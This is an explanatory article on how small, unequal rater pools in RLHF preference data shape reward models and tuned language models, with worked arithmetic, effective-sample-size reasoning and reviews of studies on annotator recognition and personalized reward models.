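# Small Rater Pools and the Influence of Individual Raters on Trained Models

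## How one person's choices enter a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgments of its answers. The model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, but this alone does not make it answer requests helpfully or safely. Developers therefore pay people to read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. They train a second model on those picks to score any answer, then adjust the language model towards answers that score highly. OpenAI built InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, this way, and the method is still a standard part of building chat assistants.

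Papers call the people who make the judgments labelers, annotators, contractors or crowdworkers. Here, *rater* covers them all, and a *rater pool* is everyone who contributed to one dataset. Pools are often small. A few dozen people may supply tens of thousands of judgments, and in some well-known datasets a handful of raters supplied most of them. How much a small pool matters depends partly on how far people differ in taste, which is an empirical question, and partly on what the training procedure does with each choice, which can be worked out by hand with a little arithmetic.

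### From a choice to a score

A preference comparison records one judgment that answer A is better than answer B for a given prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians. It comes from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, and the record holds the prompt, the two answers and that choice. Some interfaces offer an eight-step scale, from A being much better to B being much better, but developers still reduce the rating to a binary signal before training, according to Lambert's online textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The preferred answer may not be a good one, because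 the rater only has to judge it better than the alternative shown.

The second model, the *reward model*, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To connect numbers to choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means a rater picks A 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the gaps.

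Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. In symbols, developers minimise a loss over the n comparisons in the dataset:

L = −(1/n) Σ log P(the answer the rater chose beats the answer the rater rejected)

### From a score to a model's behaviour

The language model under tuning goes by the name *policy*. Reinforcement learning pushes it towards answers with high scores, but developers do not let it chase the score without limit. They subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as, so the policy maximises

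average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β is the penalty weight. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model learned.

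Liu and colleagues describe the exact solution to this trade-off. The best policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A smaller β makes score gaps count for more. Direct preference optimization, a popular method, uses this solution to fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, under the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

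### Where the rater disappears

The loss has no symbol for the person who made the choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity "hidden context": it affects the labels, but the reward model never receives it as an input. Still, one can sort the terms of the sum by rater and see what each person contributes. If rater i supplied a fraction wᵢ of the comparisons (the *contribution share*) and Lᵢ is the average loss on that rater's comparisons alone, then

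L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_kL_k

The pooled loss is a weighted average of the raters' separate losses, with weights equal to their contribution shares. These weights usually reflect how much work each rater did, not a decision about whose taste should count.

A rater's influence on InstructGPT's reward model is best measured by their share of the ranked prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. When the OpenAI team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They instead processed all comparisons from one prompt together and divided the loss by the number of comparisons, so a ranking of nine answers weighs about as much as a ranking of four.

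With more than two candidate answers, pooling raters' comparisons works like an election. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating another. Each comparison counts as one vote, so a rater who supplies 700 of every 1,000 comparisons casts 70% of the votes. They give the example of an imaginary chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most customers who give feedback come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Training on the pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts those who needed to know about it.

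Pooling raters' labels looks harmless if all raters share one preference mechanism, because it then makes no difference who supplied a label. In statistical work from 2026, Liu and colleagues write that the Bradley-Terry step implicitly makes this assumption. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) likewise write in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that standard methods treat raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of a common truth. In October 2026, *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* still attributed this assumption to most RLHF methods.

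A less strict interpretation of the Bradley-Terry model allows raters to differ by any amount. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes this usual interpretation, in which the model gives the probability that a rater drawn at random from the population will make a particular choice. The randomness comes from differences between people, and the gap between two scores summarises how the population splits. This interpretation requires raters to be drawn at random. If one person supplies most of the labels, the next label in the file most likely reflects that person's choice.

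### Two raters and a taste for length

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 comparisons between a long answer and a short one that are otherwise equally good. Rater A supplied 700 and preferred the long answer 80% of the time. Rater B supplied 300 and preferred the long answer 20% of the time. A chose the long answer 560 times and B chose it 60 times, a pooled rate of 62%. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals that pooled rate, so the fitted score gap is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49 in favour of long answers.

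Suppose a policy is tuned with a penalty weight of 0.1, from a starting model that writes long answers half the time, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. The exact solution multiplies these odds by e^(0.49/0.1), or about 134, so the best policy writes long answers about 99% of the time. The policy therefore favors long answers more strongly than rater A, who liked the short answer in one case out of five.

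If A's share had been 45% and both raters' tastes had stayed the same, the pooled rate would have been 47%, the score gap would have been slightly negative, and the policy would have written long answers about 23% of the time.

| A's share of the labels | Pooled rate for long answers | Score gap | Long answers after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 0.49 | 99% |
| 55% | 53% | 0.12 | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
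| 45% | 47% | −0.12 | 23% |
| 30% | 38% | −0.49 | 1% |

Between the second row and the fourth, A's share falls by ten points and the policy's rate of long answers falls by 54. The policy's rate falls much further mainly because of the penalty weight, β. When β is 0.1 and preferences are split nearly evenly, each point of pooled preference moves the policy by about ten points. Halpern and colleagues describe the same effect more generally. They note that a small score gap can shift a lot of probability, so aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can grow during policy optimisation.

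With β at 1, the policy in this example would write long answers 62% of the time, exactly the pooled rate. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that this match depends on the starting model's even split. A starting model that wrote long answers only 20% of the time would end at 29% instead. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer, whether 51% or 99% of the labels favor it, and minority preferences vanish from its output. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this result "preference collapse".

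The example simplifies real training. Real answers differ in many ways at once, penalty weights vary from project to project, and developers often stop before the policy reaches the mathematical optimum. The 99% is therefore a limit under stated assumptions, not a forecast. Length is a realistic choice of trait, though. Stiennon and colleagues found that their tuned models wrote longer summaries than the human-written ones they were compared with, and that controlling for length cut the raters' preference for the models' summaries by about five percentage points.

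People can also differ a good deal in how much they like length. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three fluent Bangla speakers rate eight language models' emoji summaries of 290 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra emoji was associated with a 0.33-point rise in one rater's scores, a 0.09-point rise in another's, and no reliable change in the third's. The study is too small and its task too unusual to establish how common such differences are, and nobody trained a model on these ratings. But the results do show that a panel's average score can hide quite different attitudes to length.

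### How many people a dataset really contains

When raters contribute unequal shares of a dataset, the *effective number of raters* is a better guide than a head count to how many people shaped it. It is one divided by the sum of the squared contribution shares, or 1/Σwᵢ². Ten raters with equal shares give exactly 10. Raters A and B, at 70% and 30%, give 1/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 1.7. A pool of 40 in which one person supplies half the labels and the other 39 supply equal shares of the rest gives 3.9. The statistician Leslie Kish introduced the same calculation in 1965 for surveys in which some respondents carry more weight than others.

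The formula has this form because the labels contain two kinds of disagreement, which average out differently. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) distinguish them with invented fact-checking examples in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. The first kind is a stable difference between people. Two raters each judge a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures twice, and the one with medical knowledge is right both times while the one without it is wrong both times. The second kind is noise within a person, as when a rater judges a claim about Venus and the Sun correctly the first time and wrongly the second, perhaps from tiredness.

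Call the variance between raters τ² and the variance within raters σ². Each rater then has a personal rate of preferring, say, long answers, and these rates scatter around the population's average with variance τ². The pooled estimate contains each rater's personal deviation multiplied by that rater's share, plus the average of n separate bits of noise. If the raters are independent draws from the population, the variance of the estimate is

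τ²Σwᵢ² + σ²/n

The first term is τ² divided by the effective number of raters and does not contain n. When the same people produce more labels in the same proportions, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first does not change. The extra labels give a more exact measurement of these particular people.

Suppose half of a population is like rater A and half like rater B. The true average preference for long answers is 50%, τ² is 0.09 and σ² is 0.16. If 40 raters drawn at random supply 30,000 labels in equal shares, the first term is 0.00225 and the second is about 0.000005, so the typical error of the pooled rate is 4.7 percentage points. Collecting 300,000 labels from the same 40 people leaves the error at 4.7 points, while collecting 30,000 labels from 400 people reduces it to 1.5. If one of the original 40 supplies half the labels, the error rises to about 15 points.

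The tuning step amplifies an error of 4.7 points. If the pooled rate is 54.7% when the true rate is 50%, tuning with the same penalty weight of 0.1 gives a policy that writes long answers 87% of the time.

Medical researchers already face the same statistical problem when they randomise whole clinics or villages instead of patients. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) collects sample-size formulas that include the equal-share version of the variance above, with clusters in place of raters. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) works through a planned trial of breastfeeding support with 20 midwifery teams in each arm. The planners hoped to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. If differences between teams made up 7% of the total variance, the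 smallest rise the trial could reliably detect was 12 percentage points, however many mothers each team enrolled.

Small personal differences also matter when each person handles many items. In survey research, an interviewer's manner can affect the replies. *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting* gives the factor by which this inflates the variance of an average as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of interviews per interviewer and ρ is the fraction of variance due to interviewers. For face-to-face surveys, ρ is mostly below 2%. If a rater pool had a ρ of 2% and 750 labels per rater, the variance of its average label would be about 16 times what the label count suggests.

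Researchers who evaluate language models have begun to reach the same conclusion. Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that their three raters could not rank the eight models reliably however many sentences were added, but that 27 raters could do so with the existing 290 sentences. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), taking account of each rater's habits across items raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. Both results concern the ranking of finished models. The figures do not carry over directly to reward models, which are more complicated than an average because they also generalise across prompts. But the labels used to train a reward model have the same underlying problem, because one person's labels share that person's habits.

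If raters barely differ, τ² is close to zero and a small pool is not a problem. This is the best defence of the standard practice, and Halpern and colleagues grant that the methods have worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. But there is some evidence that modelling the differences can be worthwhile. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) grouped the raters of a Reddit summary dataset by their preferences, fitted a separate reward model to each group, and reported better win rates. They could do this only because the dataset includes rater identifiers, anonymous codes that link each comparison to a person.

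### Why developers keep pools small

Given the formula, the obvious remedy is to hire more raters and ask each for fewer labels. Developers have practical reasons not to, mostly because a new rater costs more than another label from a current rater. Rutterford and colleagues note the same about trials, where an extra cluster can cost far more than an extra patient.

Training and communication take up much of that cost. In an earlier OpenAI project, raters had judged summaries by a different standard from the one the researchers wanted, and the resulting summaries pleased the raters more than the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues responded by writing detailed instructions, answering raters' questions in a shared chat room, giving them regular feedback, and tracking agreement between raters and researchers throughout. The InstructGPT team kept the onboarding and the chat room, added a screening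 test, and hired about 40 contractors. Each of these steps takes staff time for every person hired, however many pairs that person labels. Quality checks also work better on people with a long record, since it is hard to judge anyone's reliability from a few dozen labels.

The need for speed also favors keeping a small group of raters. Comparisons are most useful when the answers come from a recent version of the model under training, so developers want new labels quickly and repeatedly. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as about six weeks of weekly batches. The first weeks go to calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early data. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model. Switching to new raters would mean paying for calibration again. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference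 data and an account of how its makers collected it, so for most current systems outsiders cannot work out how much of the data each rater contributed.

Instructions and feedback also affect the terms of the variance formula. They reduce careless errors, which lowers σ², and bring raters closer to one another, which lowers τ² within the pool. By the formula, a small pool then looks adequate. But the raters converge on a particular standard, which for Stiennon and colleagues was a good summary "according to our judgments". The researchers hired raters because they could not do all the comparisons themselves, so high agreement between raters and researchers was a success. As an estimate of what people at large prefer, the same labels may be off by an amount that the formula does not include, because the formula is based on raters drawn at random from the population. Neither more labels nor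 more raters with the same training would reveal this error.

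## Crowd-written question sets whose authors a model could recognise

Each person's share of the data matters only if people have stable habits and models pick them up. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, were the first to test directly whether models do. They used questions and sentences written by crowdworkers, which probably carry more traces of a person than a choice between two answers does. These datasets are therefore a good place to look for the effect, but a poor guide to its size in preference data.

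All three datasets test a model's understanding of English. For MNLI, an author read one sentence and wrote a second that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. For OpenBookQA, an author received a scientific fact and wrote a multiple-choice question around it, including the wrong answers. For CommonsenseQA, authors wrote questions that link two everyday concepts from a public database.

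| Dataset | Examples | Authors | Largest single share | Share of the top five | Effective number of authors, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 9.6% | 22% | 67 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 17.1% | 70% | 10 |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 24% | 53% | 12 |

The last column assumes that everyone outside the top five wrote equal amounts, which gives the highest value the formula allows. On that assumption, CommonsenseQA's 132 authors are equivalent to at most 10 equal contributors. Geva and colleagues describe the common practice that causes this skew. Researchers screen crowdworkers, keep a small group who write well, and have them produce examples in bulk.

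### Telling the model who wrote the question

Geva and colleagues used BERT, a 2018 language model that was then close to the state of the art on all three datasets. They trained it on each dataset twice, once on the plain examples and once with the author's identifier added to the front of every example. The identifier contains no information about science or common sense, so it can help only if the right answer depends partly on who wrote the question, as it would if one author tended to make the correct option the longest.

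Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The CommonsenseQA gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The MNLI gain was slightly smaller, but the evidence for it is by far the strongest because MNLI is so large that a 1.6-point difference is very unlikely to be chance.

In practice a model does not receive author identifiers, so an author's habits matter only if the model can identify the author from the text. Geva and colleagues therefore trained BERT to name the author of an example, choosing from the five most productive authors and "other". They measured success by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines how many of an author's examples the model finds with how often it is right when it names that author. Random guessing in proportion to each author's share of the examples would score about 0.17 for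 CommonsenseQA's top author and 0.24 for OpenBookQA's.

BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 at recognising the five CommonsenseQA authors and 0.80 at recognising the most productive OpenBookQA author. Its MNLI scores were all below 0.5, which is weak but possibly still well above chance, since the most productive MNLI author wrote less than a tenth of the examples. In general, BERT recognised authors better the more they had written.

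BERT may have recognised authors by their subject matter rather than their style. An author who wrote a run of questions from related facts would probably repeat subject words, which a model could use to identify that author. Geva and colleagues did not separate subject from style.

### Testing on people the model has never met

Researchers usually split a dataset at random into training and test sets. This puts each author's examples in both sets, so a model that has learned an author's habits can use them to score well on the test. Splitting by author removes this advantage by keeping everything a person wrote in the same set. Geva and colleagues held out either one of the five most productive authors or a group of five less productive ones, and compared accuracy on these splits with accuracy on random splits of the same size.

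On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups of less productive authors, by 12 to 23 points. The groups were small, with roughly 45 to 130 questions each, and results varied by 6 to 9 points between repeated runs, so the 23-point figure is imprecise. The fall across all five groups is stronger evidence than the size of any one fall. On CommonsenseQA, the changes ranged from a fall of 9.5 points to a rise of 6.5, but they varied too much between runs to support much of a conclusion. On MNLI, they ranged from a fall of 4.6 points to a rise of 2.5 and varied little between runs.

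Holding out one of the most productive authors gave no clear pattern either, with accuracy falling in 7 of 15 cases. When the questions by OpenBookQA's top author, 24% of the examples, were removed from the training data, accuracy on those questions was only 0.9 points below the random split.

Some people write harder questions than others, which can affect comparisons of a model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar authors. To account for this, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a held-out author's examples into the training data, removing other examples to keep its size the same. Accuracy should rise if the model had not learned the author's habits, but change little if the questions were simply hard.

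The model's score rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the top five authors on both CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. This includes CommonsenseQA's two most productive authors, on whose questions the model had already scored 4 and 8 points above the random split without training on any of their work. Their questions were easy, which had hidden how much the model could still gain from training on examples by the same author. For the fifth OpenBookQA author, a tenth of the held-out examples is only about 36 questions. The result is good evidence against difficulty as the explanation, but it does not rule out shared subject matter, because an author's questions may be similar in topic as well as in style.

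### Why MNLI barely moved

The same procedure barely changed accuracy on MNLI. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model was more robust because MNLI has many examples and its contributions are less skewed. Holding out the top MNLI author still leaves about 364,000 examples from 379 people, so most of that author's habits probably occur in someone else's work too. Holding out the top CommonsenseQA author leaves about 9,200 examples, and four people wrote 64% of them.

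A person's share of the data seems to predict their influence on a model better than the number of examples they wrote. MNLI's top author wrote about 38,600 examples, more than twice as many as the other two datasets contain together, yet BERT recognised that author less well than any of the top five in CommonsenseQA. But MNLI also differs in size and task. It is at least 36 times as large as the others, and its authors wrote single sentences in response to a given one, which leaves less room for personal habits. The study did not test whether the effect would appear in MNLI cut down to 10,000 examples, so the results do not show how much of the protection against recognition came from even shares and how much from volume.

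Preference datasets with a few dozen raters and tens of thousands of comparisons fall between these cases. They contain more examples than the two question sets in which the writers' habits mattered, but their rater pools are no larger.

### The same test on television questions

In *What Gives the Answer Away?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) also split TVQA by author. TVQA is a set of 152,545 multiple-choice questions about television clips, written by 1,413 people. They gave a later version of BERT the questions and answers but not the clips or subtitles. It reached 49%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options, so much of the excess must come from clues in the wording.

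Yang and colleagues then took the ten most productive authors and tested on each in turn after training on the other nine. In nine of the ten cases, accuracy was lower than the 50.6% achieved on a mixed split, typically by about 11 points. They concluded, as Geva and colleagues had, that datasets should keep training and test authors separate.

The individual results are harder to interpret than the count of nine in ten suggests. Yang and colleagues also trained a separate model on 1,980 questions from each author and tested it on other questions from the same person. Setting those scores beside the held-out ones separates familiarity from difficulty, at least roughly:

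| Author's code | Change from the mixed split, when held out | Accuracy after training on nine other people | Accuracy after training on the author's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| w118 | +23.2 | 73.8% | 90.0% |
| w14 | −1.7 | 48.9% | 64.5% |
| w24 | −20.1 | 30.5% | 31.4% |
| w313 | −20.6 | 30.0% | 24.6% |

Accuracy fell most for w24 and w313, whose questions were hard even for a model trained on their own work. In the ordinary held-out test, accuracy rose sharply for w118 and barely changed for w14, but familiarity with the author added about 16 points in both cases. A split by author is therefore a fairer test than a random one, but a single drop in accuracy is weak evidence of one person's influence unless the experiment also controls for difficulty.

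### Could the instructions be to blame?

Authors may copy some of their style from the instructions they read, which usually include a few sample questions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, including Geva, examined the instructions for 14 other question sets. For each, they found the most common short word pattern in the sample questions and counted how often it appeared in the finished dataset. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the samples and about 60% of the collected questions. In one dataset on how long events last, all the samples used "how long", and so did 88% of the test questions.

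The pattern could just be the natural way to ask such questions. To check, Parmar and colleagues compared questions for two of the datasets, collected with and without samples in the instructions. The dominant pattern was much rarer without samples. This is the study's best evidence that the instructions caused the repetition.

Models also learned the patterns. Averaged over six datasets, a small model trained only on questions that followed the pattern scored about 9 points lower on questions without it, and a larger model scored about 4.5 points lower. On DROP, a set of questions about numbers in a text, the score fell from 75.7 to 31.8. Training on the full datasets closed most of these gaps. Parmar and colleagues chose the patterns by hand and looked only for repeated words, so they probably missed subtler influences.

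Instructions cannot explain everything that Geva and colleagues found. Everyone on a project normally reads the same instructions, which should make their writing more alike and individual authors harder to recognise. Shared instructions also would not explain why a model improved so much after seeing a few dozen examples from one person. But authors might still take different cues from the same instructions, which would then contribute to the differences in their writing.

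More seriously, if the researchers' samples influenced every author, splitting the data by author will not detect the resulting pattern. The held-out authors share it, so a model that relies on it will still pass the test. Good accuracy on new authors from the same project shows that the model does not depend on particular people, but not that it has learned anything beyond the project's conventions.

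### From written questions to recorded choices

Much of this applies to the people who train chat assistants, because many of them write answers as well as choose between them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the InstructGPT team's account, in which raters wrote demonstrations, or example answers, and picked between outputs, following the researchers' instructions in both tasks. A language model learns from demonstrations by imitating them, so it can pick up an author's habits of wording and structure directly. InstructGPT's later test on new labelers examined choices between outputs, not demonstrations.

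When a rater chooses between two answers and wrote neither the answers nor the prompt, the text contains no trace of the rater. BERT could infer who had written a question and adjust its answer to suit, but a reward model trained on such choices can only blend the raters' preferences in proportion to how much each contributed. If raters write their own prompts, though, the prompts may identify them. A reward model could then learn one rater's preferences and apply them to that rater's kind of prompt, which would raise its score on a test set split off at random.

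A single choice is also weak evidence of who made it. Suppose one rater prefers the longer answer 60% of the time and another 40%. Given one choice from either, the best guess at the rater is right 60% of the time. Being right 95% of the time takes about 65 choices from the same rater. For raters A and B in the earlier example, with rates of 80% and 20%, five choices are nearly enough.

Researchers have since repeated parts of the 2019 study using judgments. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) took a modern language model, built like a reward model, and gave it the identifiers of 2,614 people who had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. For raters the model had seen in training, the identifier improved predictions on new texts far more than age, gender, race and education did. For unfamiliar raters, neither helped. The demographic details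 had helped mainly when a person's combination of them was unique and so served as another identifier.

That is a clear sign that people have stable rating habits, but some of those habits would not affect comparisons. A person who finds everything slightly rude gives lower scores throughout, but may make the same choice as a lenient rater when asked which of two emails is politer, because lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change their order.

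In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar recognition test on two datasets in which the same four people had judged pairs of sentences and written a short explanation of each judgment. All four worked on the same items, so subject matter could not identify the person, which removes the main doubt about the 2019 result. On VariErr, a set of judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, a simple classifier identified the right person from one judgment and its explanation 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The classifier's input was a numerical summary of the text from which Chen and colleagues had removed much of the item's content.

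Averaging several items from the same person made recognition much easier. The classifier was right 79% of the time with 5 items and 96% of the time with 50. On the other dataset, where four people scored how closely two questions matched, it was right 87.5% of the time with one item. The four used the scale very differently. One gave low scores 59% of the time, while another gave high scores 79% of the time. Chen and colleagues did not try to recognise anyone from the judgments without the explanations. Four people are also much easier to tell apart than forty.

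The closest test on preference comparisons found no such signal. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fitted a reward model with a shared part and an adjustment for each rater. They predicted each rater's held-out choices once with that rater's own version of the model and once with a randomly chosen other rater's. On artificial data with built-in differences in taste, the rater's own version was 40 percentage points more accurate. On PRISM and on Community Alignment, a more recent public preference dataset, the two versions were about equally accurate.

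Too little data per person does not obviously explain the result, which was the same for the 37 Community Alignment raters with at least 250 comparisons each. When Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial taste in PRISM's real answers, the method detected it and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Strict instructions do not explain the result either, at least for Community Alignment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced that dataset, reports that its 3,603 raters were told to follow their own opinion rather than an outside standard.

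The finding weakens the case that a reward model learns to treat raters as individuals, but raters may differ in ways the method could not detect. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that there may be weaker preferences, or preferences that their model represents differently. Their method also works from the difference between the chosen and rejected texts, so it would miss a habit such as picking whichever answer comes first. The finding also comes from a test of prediction, which is not quite the same as a test of recognition. They tried to match people to their tastes only in the artificial data, where the method still matched about half of them to someone else's.

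Nobody appears to have repeated the 2019 recognition test on preference choices alone, by asking a model to identify the rater from prompts, answers and choices. The data exist, since *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) drew 5,373 comparisons from each of the five most active raters in OpenAI's summary dataset to fit personal reward models, a design close to the one Geva and colleagues used.

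## OpenAI's summary comparisons: whether labelers differ by taste or by error

OpenAI released its comparisons of Reddit summaries with rater identifiers, which let later researchers study why the raters disagreed so often. Training a reward model to average over these disagreements is useful if most of them are mistakes, but if they reflect taste, it overrides some people's preferences in favour of whoever labelled the most.

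### How OpenAI collected the comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters, discussed disagreements with them, and wrote instructions for a larger group, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies. New raters did paid practice on a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs they were immediately told which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the weakest. Of the 21 raters who answered an optional survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

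Before seeing the post, raters read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The instructions listed six qualities, with capturing the essence of the post at the top and matching its style at the bottom. Raters were to learn from practice and feedback how to weigh these qualities against each other. The instructions gave no exact rule for this, so two careful people could follow them and still choose differently.

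The team usually collected one label per pair, to get through as many pairs as possible. But 10% to 20% of each rater's questions came from a pool that other raters also answered, and the researchers sometimes labelled pairs too. These overlaps gave the following agreement rates, where guessing would score 50%:

| Who is compared | On which pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | Training data | 72% |
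| One rater and a researcher | Training pairs with several labels | 72% |
| The majority of three raters and a researcher | The same training pairs | 77% |
| One rater and a researcher | Pairs of summaries from one small model | 77% (±2) |
| Two researchers | Pairs of summaries from the same small model | 73% (±4) |

Raters agreed with researchers at least as often as researchers agreed with each other. After discussing a comparison, researchers agreed about 95% of the time.

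The team also tried cleaning the data, mostly without success. Leaving out raters with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them still improved the model.

### Two explanations for the same numbers

Suppose that every pair has a better summary by a standard everyone shares, and that each rater finds it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

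p² + (1 − p)² = 0.72

which gives a p of about 0.83. The majority of three such raters is right 92% of the time. If the researchers are as accurate as the raters, that majority should agree with a researcher 78% of the time, very close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues measured.

Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes. On each pair, 83% of people prefer one summary and 17% the other, and each person would choose the same way if asked again. Two people picked at random still agree 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three people still agrees with a researcher 78% of the time. Random error and stable taste produce the same agreement rates, however many people judge each pair.

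Telling taste from error requires more than one judgment from the same person. Researchers can show someone the same pair twice and see whether the choice changes, as in the fact-checking examples from Chew and colleagues. They can also follow a person across many pairs and look for a pattern, such as choosing the more detailed summary more often than colleagues do on similar material. If raters as a group pick the more detailed summary 60% of the time, each rater may pick it at that rate, or half may pick it 80% of the time and the other half 40%. With one label per pair and no rater identifiers, these two cases would be impossible to tell apart.

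Other evidence from the project is suggestive at best. The 95% agreement after discussion favours error, because it is easier to point out a missed fact than to argue someone out of a taste. But discussion can also raise agreement by leading colleagues to settle on conventions or defer to each other. Dropping weaker raters brought no improvement, which fits either explanation. The lowest agreement with researchers was about 65%, on the hardest pairs, and under the shared-standard arithmetic a rater at that level is still right 73% of the time. A rater with an unusual but consistent taste would also make mostly ordinary choices, so their labels would still be useful.

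Stiennon and colleagues attribute the disagreement to comparisons being "quite difficult and subjective", which allows for both error and differences in taste. Their hiring procedure probably also reduced the variety of taste in the released data, because applicants whose taste differed sharply from the researchers' were likely to fail the agreement threshold.

### Separate reward models for the five busiest raters

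*Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) counts 76 raters in the released data, with 1,176 ratings per person. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) give an average of about 4,000 for the 40 people who made at least 50. Dropping the light contributors cannot explain the difference, because those 40 people would have made about 160,000 labels, compared with about 89,000 for all 76. The two papers must be counting the released files differently.

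It is easier to establish that a few raters made a large share of the comparisons. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues ranked the raters by number of training comparisons, and the fifth-ranked rater had made 5,373. Shashidhar and colleagues count 92,900 training comparisons from 53 people. The top five therefore made at least about 29% of the training comparisons, and the effective number of raters is at most 37.

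Park and colleagues used those five people to test whether personal reward models predict choices better than a pooled one. To count all five equally, they randomly cut each person's training data to the size of the smallest set, which left 26,865 comparisons in total. They equalised the validation data in the same way, at 1,238 comparisons each.

Training a separate reward model for each rater avoids mixing their tastes but leaves each model with only a fifth of the data. Park and colleagues therefore split the reward model into a shared part and a personal part. The shared part turns a post and a summary into numerical features, and the personal part, trained separately for each rater, turns those features into a score. In their main version, they kept the first 70% of the language model's layers fixed as the shared part. In a simpler version, they kept the whole language model fixed and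 trained only a final layer of weights for each rater. In a third approach, they sorted the five raters into two groups and trained a reward model for each group.

On the 2024 language model Llama 3 8B, both the main personal version and the corresponding two-group version predicted held-out choices better than the pooled model (p < 0.006, from three runs). Park and colleagues charted the accuracies without stating the figures, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The simpler version did worse, which suggests that the raters differed in more than how they weighted the same ready-made features.

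In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the five-rater setup with a different way of sharing parameters between raters. They kept the language model fixed and added pairs of small trainable matrices, with one matrix in each pair shared by all raters and the other specific to each rater. With Llama 3 8B, their best version correctly predicted 74.65% of the 6,190 validation choices, against 73.25% for the best earlier method, a gain of about 87 choices. With GPT-J 6B, a model from 2021, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%, a gain of about 50. Replacing GPT-J with Llama 3 added almost 8 points, several times the gain from the better personalisation method.

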